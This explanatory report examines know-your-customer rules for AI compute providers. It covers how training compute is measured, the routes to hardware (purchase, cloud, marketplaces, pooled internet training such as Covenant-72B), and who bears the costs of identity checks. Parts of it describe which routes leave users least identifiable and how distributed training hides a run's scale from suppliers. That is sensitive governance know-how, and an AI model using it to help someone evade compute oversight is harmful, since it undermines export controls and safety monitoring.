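# Anonymous access to AI training hardware and know-your-customer rules for compute

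## What does it mean to use AI training hardware without an identity check?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from processors built for AI work, called AI chips, which people can buy, rent by the hour, or pool with other people's chips over the internet. Some suppliers confirm who their customers are, but many do not. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who a customer is, who owns it, and whether its activity fits its stated purpose. Banks have followed such rules for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend them to compute providers, the companies that rent out chips. Microsoft had already suggested a similar idea.

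People who use AI training hardware without an identity check are anonymous to varying degrees. A provider may have a customer's name and card number without having verified either, yet an investigator could probably trace the customer through the card. If a network has only a cryptocurrency address, the investigator has much less information to use. It therefore helps to consider what the supplier knows about the user in each case and whether anyone has confirmed it.

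### Chips, operations and TPP

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on screens. Researchers began training AI systems on them in earnest around 2010 to 2012, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the era of deep learning from that change. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, are typical data-centre GPUs. Developers of large AI models connect thousands of these chips with fast networking and run them as one machine, called a cluster.

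Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP because the abbreviations look almost the same.

For a language model there is a simple way to estimate the size of a run. The model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then:

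training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, explains the six by counting the operations in a standard layer of a neural network. To process one token, the layer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards from the model's error, which takes two more operations per parameter to find how the error depends on the layer's inputs and another two to find how it depends on the parameters, for a total of six. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, including part of the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text.

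Developers still use this method, with adjustments for newer designs. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) calls it standard practice and counts a token each time the model processes it. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the paper counts only those active parameters.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens).

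A company that rents out chips does not normally know how many parameters or tokens its customer is using. But it bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how many chips the customer occupied and for how long. Egan and Heim point out that it can convert chip-hours into operations. Another example in the Commission's guidelines converts 370,000 hours on H100 chips into 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That implies about 490 trillion operations per second from each chip, roughly half of the H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers. Real runs are slower than the top speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At the same pace, the 3.8-billion-parameter model would need about 43,000 chip-hours, or 64 H100s for four weeks.

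US export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives this definition in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The H100 has a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to the *GPU Glossary* published by the cloud company Modal, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

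The formula multiplies speed by bit length because a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones, so its raw speed depends on which kind is used. The H100 performs only 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but 989 times 16 is again about 15,800. The B200 reaches 36,000 with either its 8-bit or its 4-bit speed. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest counts.

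Many manufacturers' brochures advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip a share of the numbers because they are zero. This can mislead readers, since the export rules count only the ordinary "dense" speed. To correct for the difference, AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* halves Nvidia's published figures before comparing them with AMD's own.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class under the export rules. That threshold is less than a third of the H100's score, and some chips below it also fall into the class if they pack enough performance into a small area. Regulators can also add up TPP across chips and apply it to a whole building. The US remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, takes this approach. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence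 for controlled chips bound for a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100s, or 333 B200s.

TPP does not account for memory, which often determines how fast a chip works in practice. A separate rule on sales to China therefore sets limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

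### Four routes to the hardware

A developer who wants to train a model can buy the chips. Companies that sell data-centre servers mostly deal with other companies, and they usually know the buyer's name, delivery address and bank. A shop that sells a gaming graphics card may know only a card number, or nothing if the customer pays cash. In either case, the seller cannot see what the chip computes after the sale, and may never learn who the new owner is if the buyer resells it. Egan and Heim call export controls on chips blunt because nobody can take back an exported chip or control its use from a distance.

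Most AI development happens on chips rented from a cloud provider, which keeps the hardware in its own data centre and sells time on it. To open an account, a small customer typically enters a name, an email address and a payment card, while a large one signs a contract and deals with a sales team that knows it well. Allison and Triolo (2024) note in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that cloud companies routinely collect names and addresses and can see when a customer uses a lot of capacity.

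Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a cloud provider tell a training run from other work and measure its size without reading the customer's code or data. Providers can also cut off a customer's access at any time, which chip sellers cannot do. But the name on an account is only what the customer typed in, and in 2023 US cloud companies had no obligation to verify it before giving access to advanced chips (Egan and Heim, 2023).

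On a *marketplace*, the company that runs the website need not own any chips. It matches people who need compute with people who have some to spare, from small data centres to individuals with a few GPUs at home. The marketplace usually holds the user's email address and a means of payment, which may be a card or a cryptocurrency address, and some marketplaces verify some of their users. The owner of the chips may learn nothing about who sent the job. A card payment can be traced to a bank that has presumably checked its own customer. A cryptocurrency address is a string of characters used to send and receive money, and anyone can create one without giving a name. Its payments are often recorded on a public ledger, though, so investigators can sometimes follow them to an exchange that knows who the person is.

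The remaining route is to *pool* chips through decentralised training, in which many independent parties train one model together over the internet. Software gives each participant part of the work and combines the results. Some of these networks are permissionless, so anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without approval or identification. Such a network may record a participant's internet address, and a cryptocurrency address if it pays rewards, but hold no other information about them. It is also unclear whom a KYC check would cover, because the contributors supply the hardware, someone else may have designed the model, and a third group may download the result. None of them is a customer in the way that a cloud provider's clients are.

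### What a bank does

Banks check their customers in five steps to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, under standards that governments coordinate internationally.

1. **Identify.** The bank asks who the customer is. A person gives a name, a date of birth and an address; a company gives its registered name and number.
2. **Verify.** The bank compares the answers with something the customer does not control, such as a passport or a public company register.
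3. **Find the beneficial owner.** A company can belong to another company, which belongs to a third. The bank follows the chain until it reaches the people who in the end own or control the customer. Many countries set the line for ownership at a quarter of the shares.
4. **Monitor.** The bank watches whether the account behaves as the customer said it would. A bakery that starts to receive large transfers from abroad every week will attract questions.
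5. **Report.** If the bank suspects a crime, it tells a government agency, as a rule without telling the customer.

With an email address and a payment card, a compute provider can complete the first step and perhaps a small part of the second. Finding the beneficial owner takes much more work. It is also the step most relevant to evasion, because someone a provider would refuse can set up a company that it would accept. Monitoring would be fairly easy to apply to compute, since providers already measure usage and could ask why a customer that signed up to host a website has booked a thousand GPUs.

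### Why regulators look at hardware

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

Compute is *detectable*. By their figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. Clusters have grown since. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the industry now has to link sites across regions, because one site cannot power and cool clusters this large. Projects of this size need building permits and grid connections, and satellites can photograph them. An owner could still hide a smaller data centre underground or inside a factory. Photographs also don't show who is renting the machines or what they are running, and a check on customers would add some of that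 information.

AI training hardware is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users can't use the same capacity at once. Data and algorithms lack this property, since anyone who has downloaded a published paper can pass it on at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

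Compute is also *quantifiable* in a way that a research team's talent is not. An inspector can count chips and look up their speeds, and a law can set a threshold in FLOP or TPP.

Finally, *few suppliers* make the hardware. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs above 90 percent. Renting was concentrated too. Allison and Triolo estimated in the same year that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure. A regulator who wants to reach most of the supply therefore needs to deal with only a few companies.

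These arguments apply to big clusters and weaken as the amount of compute falls. Sixty-four chips in a rented room do not show up on a satellite image. A marketplace or pooled network can draw on many small owners, so the supply of compute to users is much less concentrated than chip manufacturing. Sastry and colleagues partly acknowledge this, warning that decentralised training could undermine detectability and recommending that any controls exclude small-scale compute.

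People disagree about whether the check is worth having, even for large customers. Egan and Heim want it because a provider that knows its customers can report or cut off one that works for a hostile military or is building something dangerous. But to find that customer, the provider also has to question harmless ones. Some of these will lose access because they lack the right documents or come from the wrong country. For those who pass, the provider will hold a record of who they are and how much they are training, which a government can demand or someone can steal. Allison and Triolo report that when the United States drew up such rules for foreign cloud customers, a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the plan endangered privacy and trade secrets.

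## What can be trained on hardware whose users were never identified?

Pooled networks have trained language models to roughly the standard that large companies reached in 2023, using chips from contributors whom the organisers knew only by an account or a cryptographic key. People who start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, need far less hardware and can begin with a stronger model than any pooled network has produced. Neither group can yet build a new model that matches the most capable current ones.

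### How a training run fits through a home connection

In a data centre, chips that train a model together exchange results after every small step. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a copy of the model and processes its own batch of text. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's error. The chips average their gradients, make the same adjustment and move on to the next batch. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so each chip or group has to send and receive billions of numbers at every step.

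Home connections are much too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, trained at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

Developers get around the problem by exchanging results less often and sending less each time. With DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, participants can take up to 500 steps between exchanges and lose only a little quality. Later methods also compress what participants send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used one called SparseLoCo, which works in rounds:

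1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, 30 in this case, on its own share of the data.
3. Each subtracts its trained copy from the copy it started with. The difference records how far every parameter moved.
4. Each compresses the difference. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096, keeps the 64 largest changes in each block and rounds them to 2 bits. It carries most of the remainder over to its next update, so small changes that keep pointing the same way get through eventually.
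5. Each uploads its update, downloads the others and averages them. Everyone applies the average to the shared starting model, and all the copies are identical again.

The last step follows a simple formula:

new model = old model − α × average of the compressed differences

The number α sets how far the model moves. Lidin and colleagues kept it at 1 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.65 when progress slowed.

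At 32 bits per number, a block of 4,096 changes takes 131,072 bits. The compression leaves 64 changes, each needing 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, for a total of 896 bits. This makes the update about 146 times smaller.

Training this way has two drawbacks. Chips sit idle while updates travel, and copies of the model drift apart when they train alone, so their average is a little worse than a model whose copies were synchronized at every step. Using published experiments with DiLoCo, Epoch AI estimates that eight participants need about 1.5 times the compute of a single cluster to reach the same quality. If every further eightfold increase in participants multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, then 10,000 participants would need about six times the compute. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and the real penalty may be lower with newer methods, since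 SparseLoCo's developers report that it outperforms DiLoCo. But no one has yet tried to average anywhere near 10,000 full copies of a large model.

### Covenant-72B

One of the first large runs of this kind was INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The run used up to 14 machines with eight H100s each, and Prime Intellect approved all the participants. The resulting model was weak, scoring 32.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing would give 25 percent.

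Covenant AI, a company that develops AI on blockchains, let anyone join. It began training on 12 September 2025, according to the project's newsletter, Templar Research's *checkpoint one*, and published the results in March 2026. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, slightly short of the 1.2 trillion the team had aimed for. Its size was therefore:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

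That is about eight times the size of INTELLECT-1. Each participant had to supply at least eight B200 chips. The organisers capped contributions at 20 participants per round, and the average was 16.9. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, the figure was about 82 percent, with a model a seventh of the size.

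A network that lets strangers in has to detect bad work. Covenant AI did this with software called Gauntlet, which measures whether a participant's update reduces the model's error on samples of text. Each participant receives its own portion of the training data. If an update helps more with random text than with that portion, the participant may have copied someone else's work, and Gauntlet gives it a negative score. The software also rescales updates so that one participant cannot dominate the average. In a typical round, about 24 participants submitted updates and Gauntlet used 17. The organisers intended some of this surplus, because they wanted replacements ready when somebody dropped out.

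The run used the Bittensor blockchain, which pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency. Lidin and colleagues counted the identifiers registered on the blockchain and concluded that there were at least 70 participants, since an identifier can pass to a new owner. However, the count does not rule out one person holding several identifiers, so the number of people could also be lower, and the organisers did not need to know it.

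Other companies may have known more about the participants. Each participant had to store its updates in an account with Cloudflare, a large internet company, and anyone who rented chips also had an account with the supplier. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections. That description is hard to reconcile with the hardware. Cruz's *Orion-100B* puts the rent for eight B200s at about $50 an hour in mid-2026. Cruz is developing a rival system, but his objection that "almost no one can join" on those terms is reasonable.

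Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, while LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 Meta model of almost the same size, scored 65.6. LLaMA-2-70B did better on five of the six other tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, although some of the differences were small. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B came close to its results with a little over half that compute. But the two models learned from different data with different training recipes, so it is impossible to tell how much quality Covenant AI lost by training over the internet.

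The result shows that strangers can train a usable model of this size together. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judges that people would have enjoyed using such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might now find it a bit old-fashioned.

### Consumer GPUs, and larger plans

Covenant's participants needed powerful machines because each had to hold the entire model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research avoided this by dividing a model into seven stages and giving each contributor only one. Text passes through the stages in order over the internet, and the corrections travel back the same way. The developers designed the model so that the signals between stages are about a hundredth of their normal size. Contributors who hold the same stage average a small random sample of their parameters from time to time, without pausing training.

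Pluralis tested the system for 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. In that time, 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each unit of computing power processed 63 percent as many tokens as it would have in a central cluster of H100s, and the model was only slightly worse than a centrally trained one. The run took 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's total, so consumer GPUs can do serious training, but so far at a much smaller scale.

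Pluralis calls the Pluralis-8B run permissionless, but the company kept considerable control over it. A central service checked that each machine was fast enough and ran unmodified software, then issued it a temporary credential tied to an account and a cryptographic key. Pluralis could exclude a contributor by not renewing the credential. The company's own machines also ran the first 5,000 steps alone and handled the first and last stages throughout. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) had observed in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that no training network was yet fully decentralised, and Pluralis-8B was not either.

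Other developers want to lower the hardware requirements further. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that gives each block of a model its own training target, so a worker needs only a few gigabytes of GPU memory. In experiments, the resulting model was almost as good as one trained normally. But the experiments covered only small models, and in simulations quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of the updates arrived in time.

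Orion-100B, announced after Covenant-72B, has more parameters (100 billion) but used some 700 times less compute, about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Cruz presents it as the largest language-model training run yet conducted over the open internet. His company, Macrocosmos, stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. It used 48 older A100 chips in five US data centres and was not open to outsiders. Cruz also describes it as a demonstration that the system works at this model size, which is fair.

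In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor after Covenant's founder accused one of the network's co-founders of controlling it centrally. The remaining participants planned a trillion-parameter training run for May, BlockEden.xyz reported. There is no sign that they completed it. The same part of the network, now called Teutonic, has since produced a 10-billion-parameter model through an open competition, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*.

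### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models overall, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

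Epoch AI doubts that this will happen by 2030. It expects engineers to cope with slow connections, since they have yet to combine several existing compression methods at scale. Getting enough chips looks harder. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the time, and the largest data centre held less than 2 percent of them, so in principle there was plenty of hardware to pool. But the chips' owners mostly have other uses for them, and companies that can afford a data centre have little reason to train over the public internet.

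To estimate how large a network might grow, Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for research on proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4 and other frontier models of its generation. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could build a roughly one-gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

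Both comparisons are loose. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's speed does not translate directly to AI training, because protein simulation is a very different kind of work. The Bitcoin comparison is only about money, and it assumes that a training network could reward its contributors as well as Bitcoin does. Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. Even then, they would need extra compute to make up for the quality lost through infrequent exchanges.

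The networks may also have started further behind frontier data centres than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues later published imply only about 8 × 10¹⁶ with all 20 participants at work, which would make the data centre nearly 4,000 times faster.

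The rapid growth has not continued in 2026, at least in public. At 20 times a year, the largest training run over the internet should have reached roughly 10²⁵ FLOP by now, but Covenant-72B still appears to hold the record at about a twentieth of that. More hardware may be available than the record suggests. BlockEden.xyz reported in April that Gensyn, a newly launched network, claimed capacity equal to more than 5,000 H100s. If the claim is right and all those chips worked efficiently on one model for 100 days, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Gensyn is a marketplace for many separate jobs, and a single run on that scale would need far better coordination than anyone has demonstrated.

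New information has lowered estimates of the compute needed to train a frontier model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some took much less and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most of these models therefore took at most about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, whereas Epoch AI estimated a factor of 1,000 for the very largest models.

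The gap in ability remains very wide. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and a network without those algorithms gets less from every operation. It could close this part of the gap quickly if the methods became public. But Kryś and colleagues argue that the large companies can likewise adopt any technique that helps the networks and then apply it to far more hardware.

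Covenant-72B had about 160 GPUs at a time, still far fewer than a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst at Epoch AI says such a run would need at least 200,000.

### Adapting a model that already exists

Most people who want a capable model have no reason to train one from scratch, because they can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen to change its behaviour. It takes about the same amount of computation per token as the original training, because the model has the same number of parameters, but it needs far fewer tokens because the model has already learned language and many facts.

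Covenant-72B, a recent model, took far less compute to fine-tune than to train originally. After the main run, its developers fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code and mathematics, equal to about 1.3 percent of the 1.1 trillion used in that run. By the usual formula, the fine-tuning took 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. One machine with eight B200s, running at the pace of Covenant's participants, could do it in about 17 days for about $21,000 at the price Cruz quotes. The same machine would need about three and a half years for the original training, at a cost of more than $1.5 million.

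The fine-tuned model answers questions in conversation and scored 64.7 percent on a test of following instructions, compared with 40.7 percent for Meta's chat version of LLaMA-2-70B. Its MMLU score stayed almost the same, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it has learned. Turning a raw model into a general assistant is a fairly thorough change, and narrower changes can need far fewer tokens.

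Memory can be a bigger obstacle than the number of operations, because a large model does not fit on a gaming card. In BigScience's volunteer network, *Petals*, a person with one consumer GPU loads a small part of the model and connects to others who hold the rest. The project offers fine-tuning of models with up to 405 billion parameters this way, but it is slow, generating text at up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

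Reinforcement learning, a more demanding kind of adaptation, may suit pooled hardware even better. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Much of the work is generating the attempts. Machines can do this separately with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, and they only need to send back text. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, which began as an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

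This could matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning now accounts for large gains in ability. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on how well they had learned to predict text in initial training and on an index of overall capability. GPT-4o and o3 were almost equal on the first measure, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Someone who can do reinforcement learning on a good open-weight model might therefore make it much more capable without repeating the expensive initial training.

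Pooled networks have not shown such gains so far. INTELLECT-2 seems to have performed slightly worse than the model it started from, although Kryś and colleagues caution that this may be due to flaws common to this kind of training rather than the use of scattered machines. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

### What one person, a small group and a network can reach

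The amounts in this table assume $50 an hour for eight B200s and the pace of Covenant's participants. They leave out staff, data and failed attempts, which can easily cost more than the final run.

| Who | Rent for chips | Total compute | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $1,000 | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 billion tokens |
| Small group | $200,000 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Training a model the size of INTELLECT-1 from scratch |
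| Pooled network | $1.6 million, shared | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Training a model the size of Covenant-72B from scratch |

One person can adapt an existing model but cannot build a competitive one. A thousand dollars would pay for training a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, which is useful for learning or research and little else. For modest fine-tuning, a gaming card bought for cash may be enough. This is the easiest way to remain completely unidentified, because no provider is involved.

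A small group with a few hundred thousand dollars doesn't need to train over the internet. It could match INTELLECT-1's compute in a single data centre by renting eight machines with eight B200s each for three weeks, and the chips would spend less time idle. The same money could pay for about nine fine-tuning runs on a 72-billion-parameter model, each as thorough as Covenant AI's. The group would need an account with a provider, but not necessarily a provider that verifies its customers.

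A start-up renting chips in the ordinary way could have afforded to train even Covenant-72B, so pooled networks have not yet exceeded the scale that money alone can buy. But they let people contribute hardware they already own, and they divide the work so that no supplier needs to see more than a small part of it. A supplier who rented eight B200s to one of Covenant's participants would have seen a fairly small customer, with no obvious sign that the customer was helping to train a much larger model. If a network ever grew to the size of Folding@home, the same would be true of a run 40 times larger.

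Named companies designed INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, chose the training data and published the results, while unidentified people supplied chips. But a network may not need its original organisers. Less than two weeks after Covenant AI left Bittensor, BlockEden.xyz reported that volunteers had restarted Covenant AI's three projects from the published code without a central operator.

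## Who loses when compute requires an identity?

Identity checks hurt small customers most, especially those who rent from another country, because checking them can cost a provider more than those customers spend. Customers who pass lose some privacy, and small providers take on costs that large ones can afford.

Much of the evidence comes from a dispute over a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. The rule would have made American cloud companies verify the identities of all their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. Civil-liberties groups, trade associations and think tanks submitted comments that April. The trade associations represent companies that would have had to pay for the checks. Many of the comments concern cloud services in general, including web hosting and file storage, so they apply only partly to renting AI chips.

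Supporters of checks can reasonably reply that they should begin only at large amounts of compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, is more than 30,000 times what one person can get for $1,000. Almost everyone who rents chips would stay below it, and a company that spends millions on them already signs a contract in its own name. The identity checks proposed in 2024, however, covered foreign customers of any size, even those on a free trial (Federal Register, 2024).

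### People without papers or cards

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*. Over half are children whose births nobody registered, so fewer than 400 million are adults. Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* reports that 95 percent of adults in low- and middle-income countries have identification. The main exception is Sub-Saharan Africa, where about one adult in five lacks it.

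Presumably few of these people would otherwise rent GPUs, so the totals greatly overstate the loss. But an identity requirement can exclude people from even a basic service. In a World Bank survey, 41 percent of adults without identification said they could not buy a SIM card.

A more common problem is having a document that a foreign company can't verify. About 2.9 billion people have no access to a digital identity system for online transactions. Even in the surveyed countries that have one, only about 32 percent of adults own a digital ID, ranging from 5 percent in Bolivia to 81 percent in Turkey. For everyone else, a provider has to examine scans of paper documents. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, points out that staff would have to check these by hand, remotely, and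 in many languages. It doubts that most cloud companies could do this well. A company could avoid the work by accepting documents from only a few countries, but then a student with a genuine identity card from elsewhere couldn't open an account.

Payment is already an obstacle. The World Bank's *Mobile-Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025) counts 1.3 billion adults without a financial account, of whom 530 million have a smartphone. In low- and middle-income countries, 42 percent of adults made a digital payment to a merchant in 2024, but some of them used local mobile-money services that a foreign cloud company may not accept. An identity check might change little for people who cannot pay anyway, but some marketplaces and pooled networks accept cryptocurrency, and checking every customer would close that route to people without papers. Checking only customers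 who rent large amounts of compute would leave it open, since hardly anyone who lacks both papers and a bank account is going to rent a thousand GPUs.

### Researchers who have to rent abroad

Many countries have no large AI data centre. Researchers there who need more than a few chips have to rent them abroad, as foreign customers. The Commerce Department's rule would have affected a large share of these researchers because American companies dominated the cloud market.

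University researchers elsewhere are often short of chips as well. A university can sign a contract and prove that it exists, but a student who pays for her own experiments has to pass the check herself. The check is awkward for universities too, because the proposal asked for each customer's beneficial owners and a public university has no shareholders. The provider would have to decide whose identity to verify, and if that took weeks, a student might miss a conference deadline.

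People in sanctioned countries may be able to prove who they are and lose access as a result. The proposal would have let the Commerce Department restrict accounts from entire foreign jurisdictions as well as from individuals. Allison and Triolo write that the department could have used this power against customers in countries with a history of sponsoring cyberattacks. A medical researcher in such a country could have lost access along with military hackers.

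Sanctions exclude these users, and an identity check helps providers apply the sanctions, but it also affects people whose use is lawful. They would have to persuade a provider of this when it earns little from them and risks a fine or criminal penalties if it makes a mistake. Many providers would find it easier to refuse. A high threshold for identity checks would not necessarily help, since sanctions can apply to small purchases too.

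### A register of who trains what

Under the proposal, a provider would have had to keep each foreign customer's name, address, phone number, and card number or cryptocurrency address, and the IP address and time of every account access. It would have had to keep these records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. For customers training the large models covered by the rule, the provider would also have had to tell the government how much compute the training run needed, when it would start and finish, and how the customer protected its systems.

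The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, objected that records like these would attract the same kinds of attackers the rule was meant to stop. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warns that governments could demand the records and that civil society groups could be harmed. The danger would have extended beyond the United States, because foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have had to keep similar records. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from a trade group whose members include major cloud providers, adds that other governments could copy the rule and use it against dissidents, journalists and human rights workers.

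Although the rule was about foreigners, Americans would have had to identify themselves too. Otherwise, as ITIF observes, a foreign customer could avoid the check by claiming to be American. A driving licence would not have been enough, since foreign visitors can get one. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected providers to ask for a passport, a permanent resident's card or possibly a birth certificate, and to keep copies in case of an audit.

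The group also argued that the reporting requirement was illegal. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law from 1986, generally requires the government to obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant before it can make a provider hand over customer records. The proposed rule would have made providers send them automatically. The group did not think that keeping the records would break the same law, but it asked the department to have providers destroy identity documents promptly after checking an American's status, and keep less data on foreigners for a shorter time.

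An identity check takes away more privacy when the provider knows less about the customer to begin with. In most cases the check adds a confirmed legal name and perhaps a copy of a passport. A company with a signed contract loses little. A journalist who rents a GPU under a pseudonym to fine-tune a model on leaked documents could lose the protection that made the project possible.

It is hard to tell how many such people there are. When the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group made up mostly of small and medium-sized companies, described users under repressive governments, it meant people who rely on private browsing, forums and file storage. They surely far outnumber dissidents training AI models. The journalist's project would need little compute, so a high threshold would exempt it.

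The threshold does not keep trade secrets safe, however, because the customers above it have the most to protect. Their provider already knows who they are, but they have not disclosed to a foreign government when their next model will be ready. The provider may also be a competitor, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent out chips and develop AI models. ITIF notes that cloud companies do not normally collect such details about how customers use the service. Requiring them to do so would create a commercial risk even if no records leaked.

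### What a check costs

The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It assumed 25 at the low end and 1,837 at the high end. For the checks themselves, its calculation was:

annual cost = companies × new accounts per company × cost of one check

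The department allowed 20 minutes for each check, which comes to about $39 for a manager who costs $118 an hour with overheads. For 1,837 companies with 1,000 new accounts each, the total is about $72 million. Keeping the companies' procedures up to date would cost about the same again.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called these figures unrealistic. It cited a survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software, in which a single customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. At those prices, reviewing the same 1.8 million accounts would cost $0.9 billion to $8.3 billion a year.

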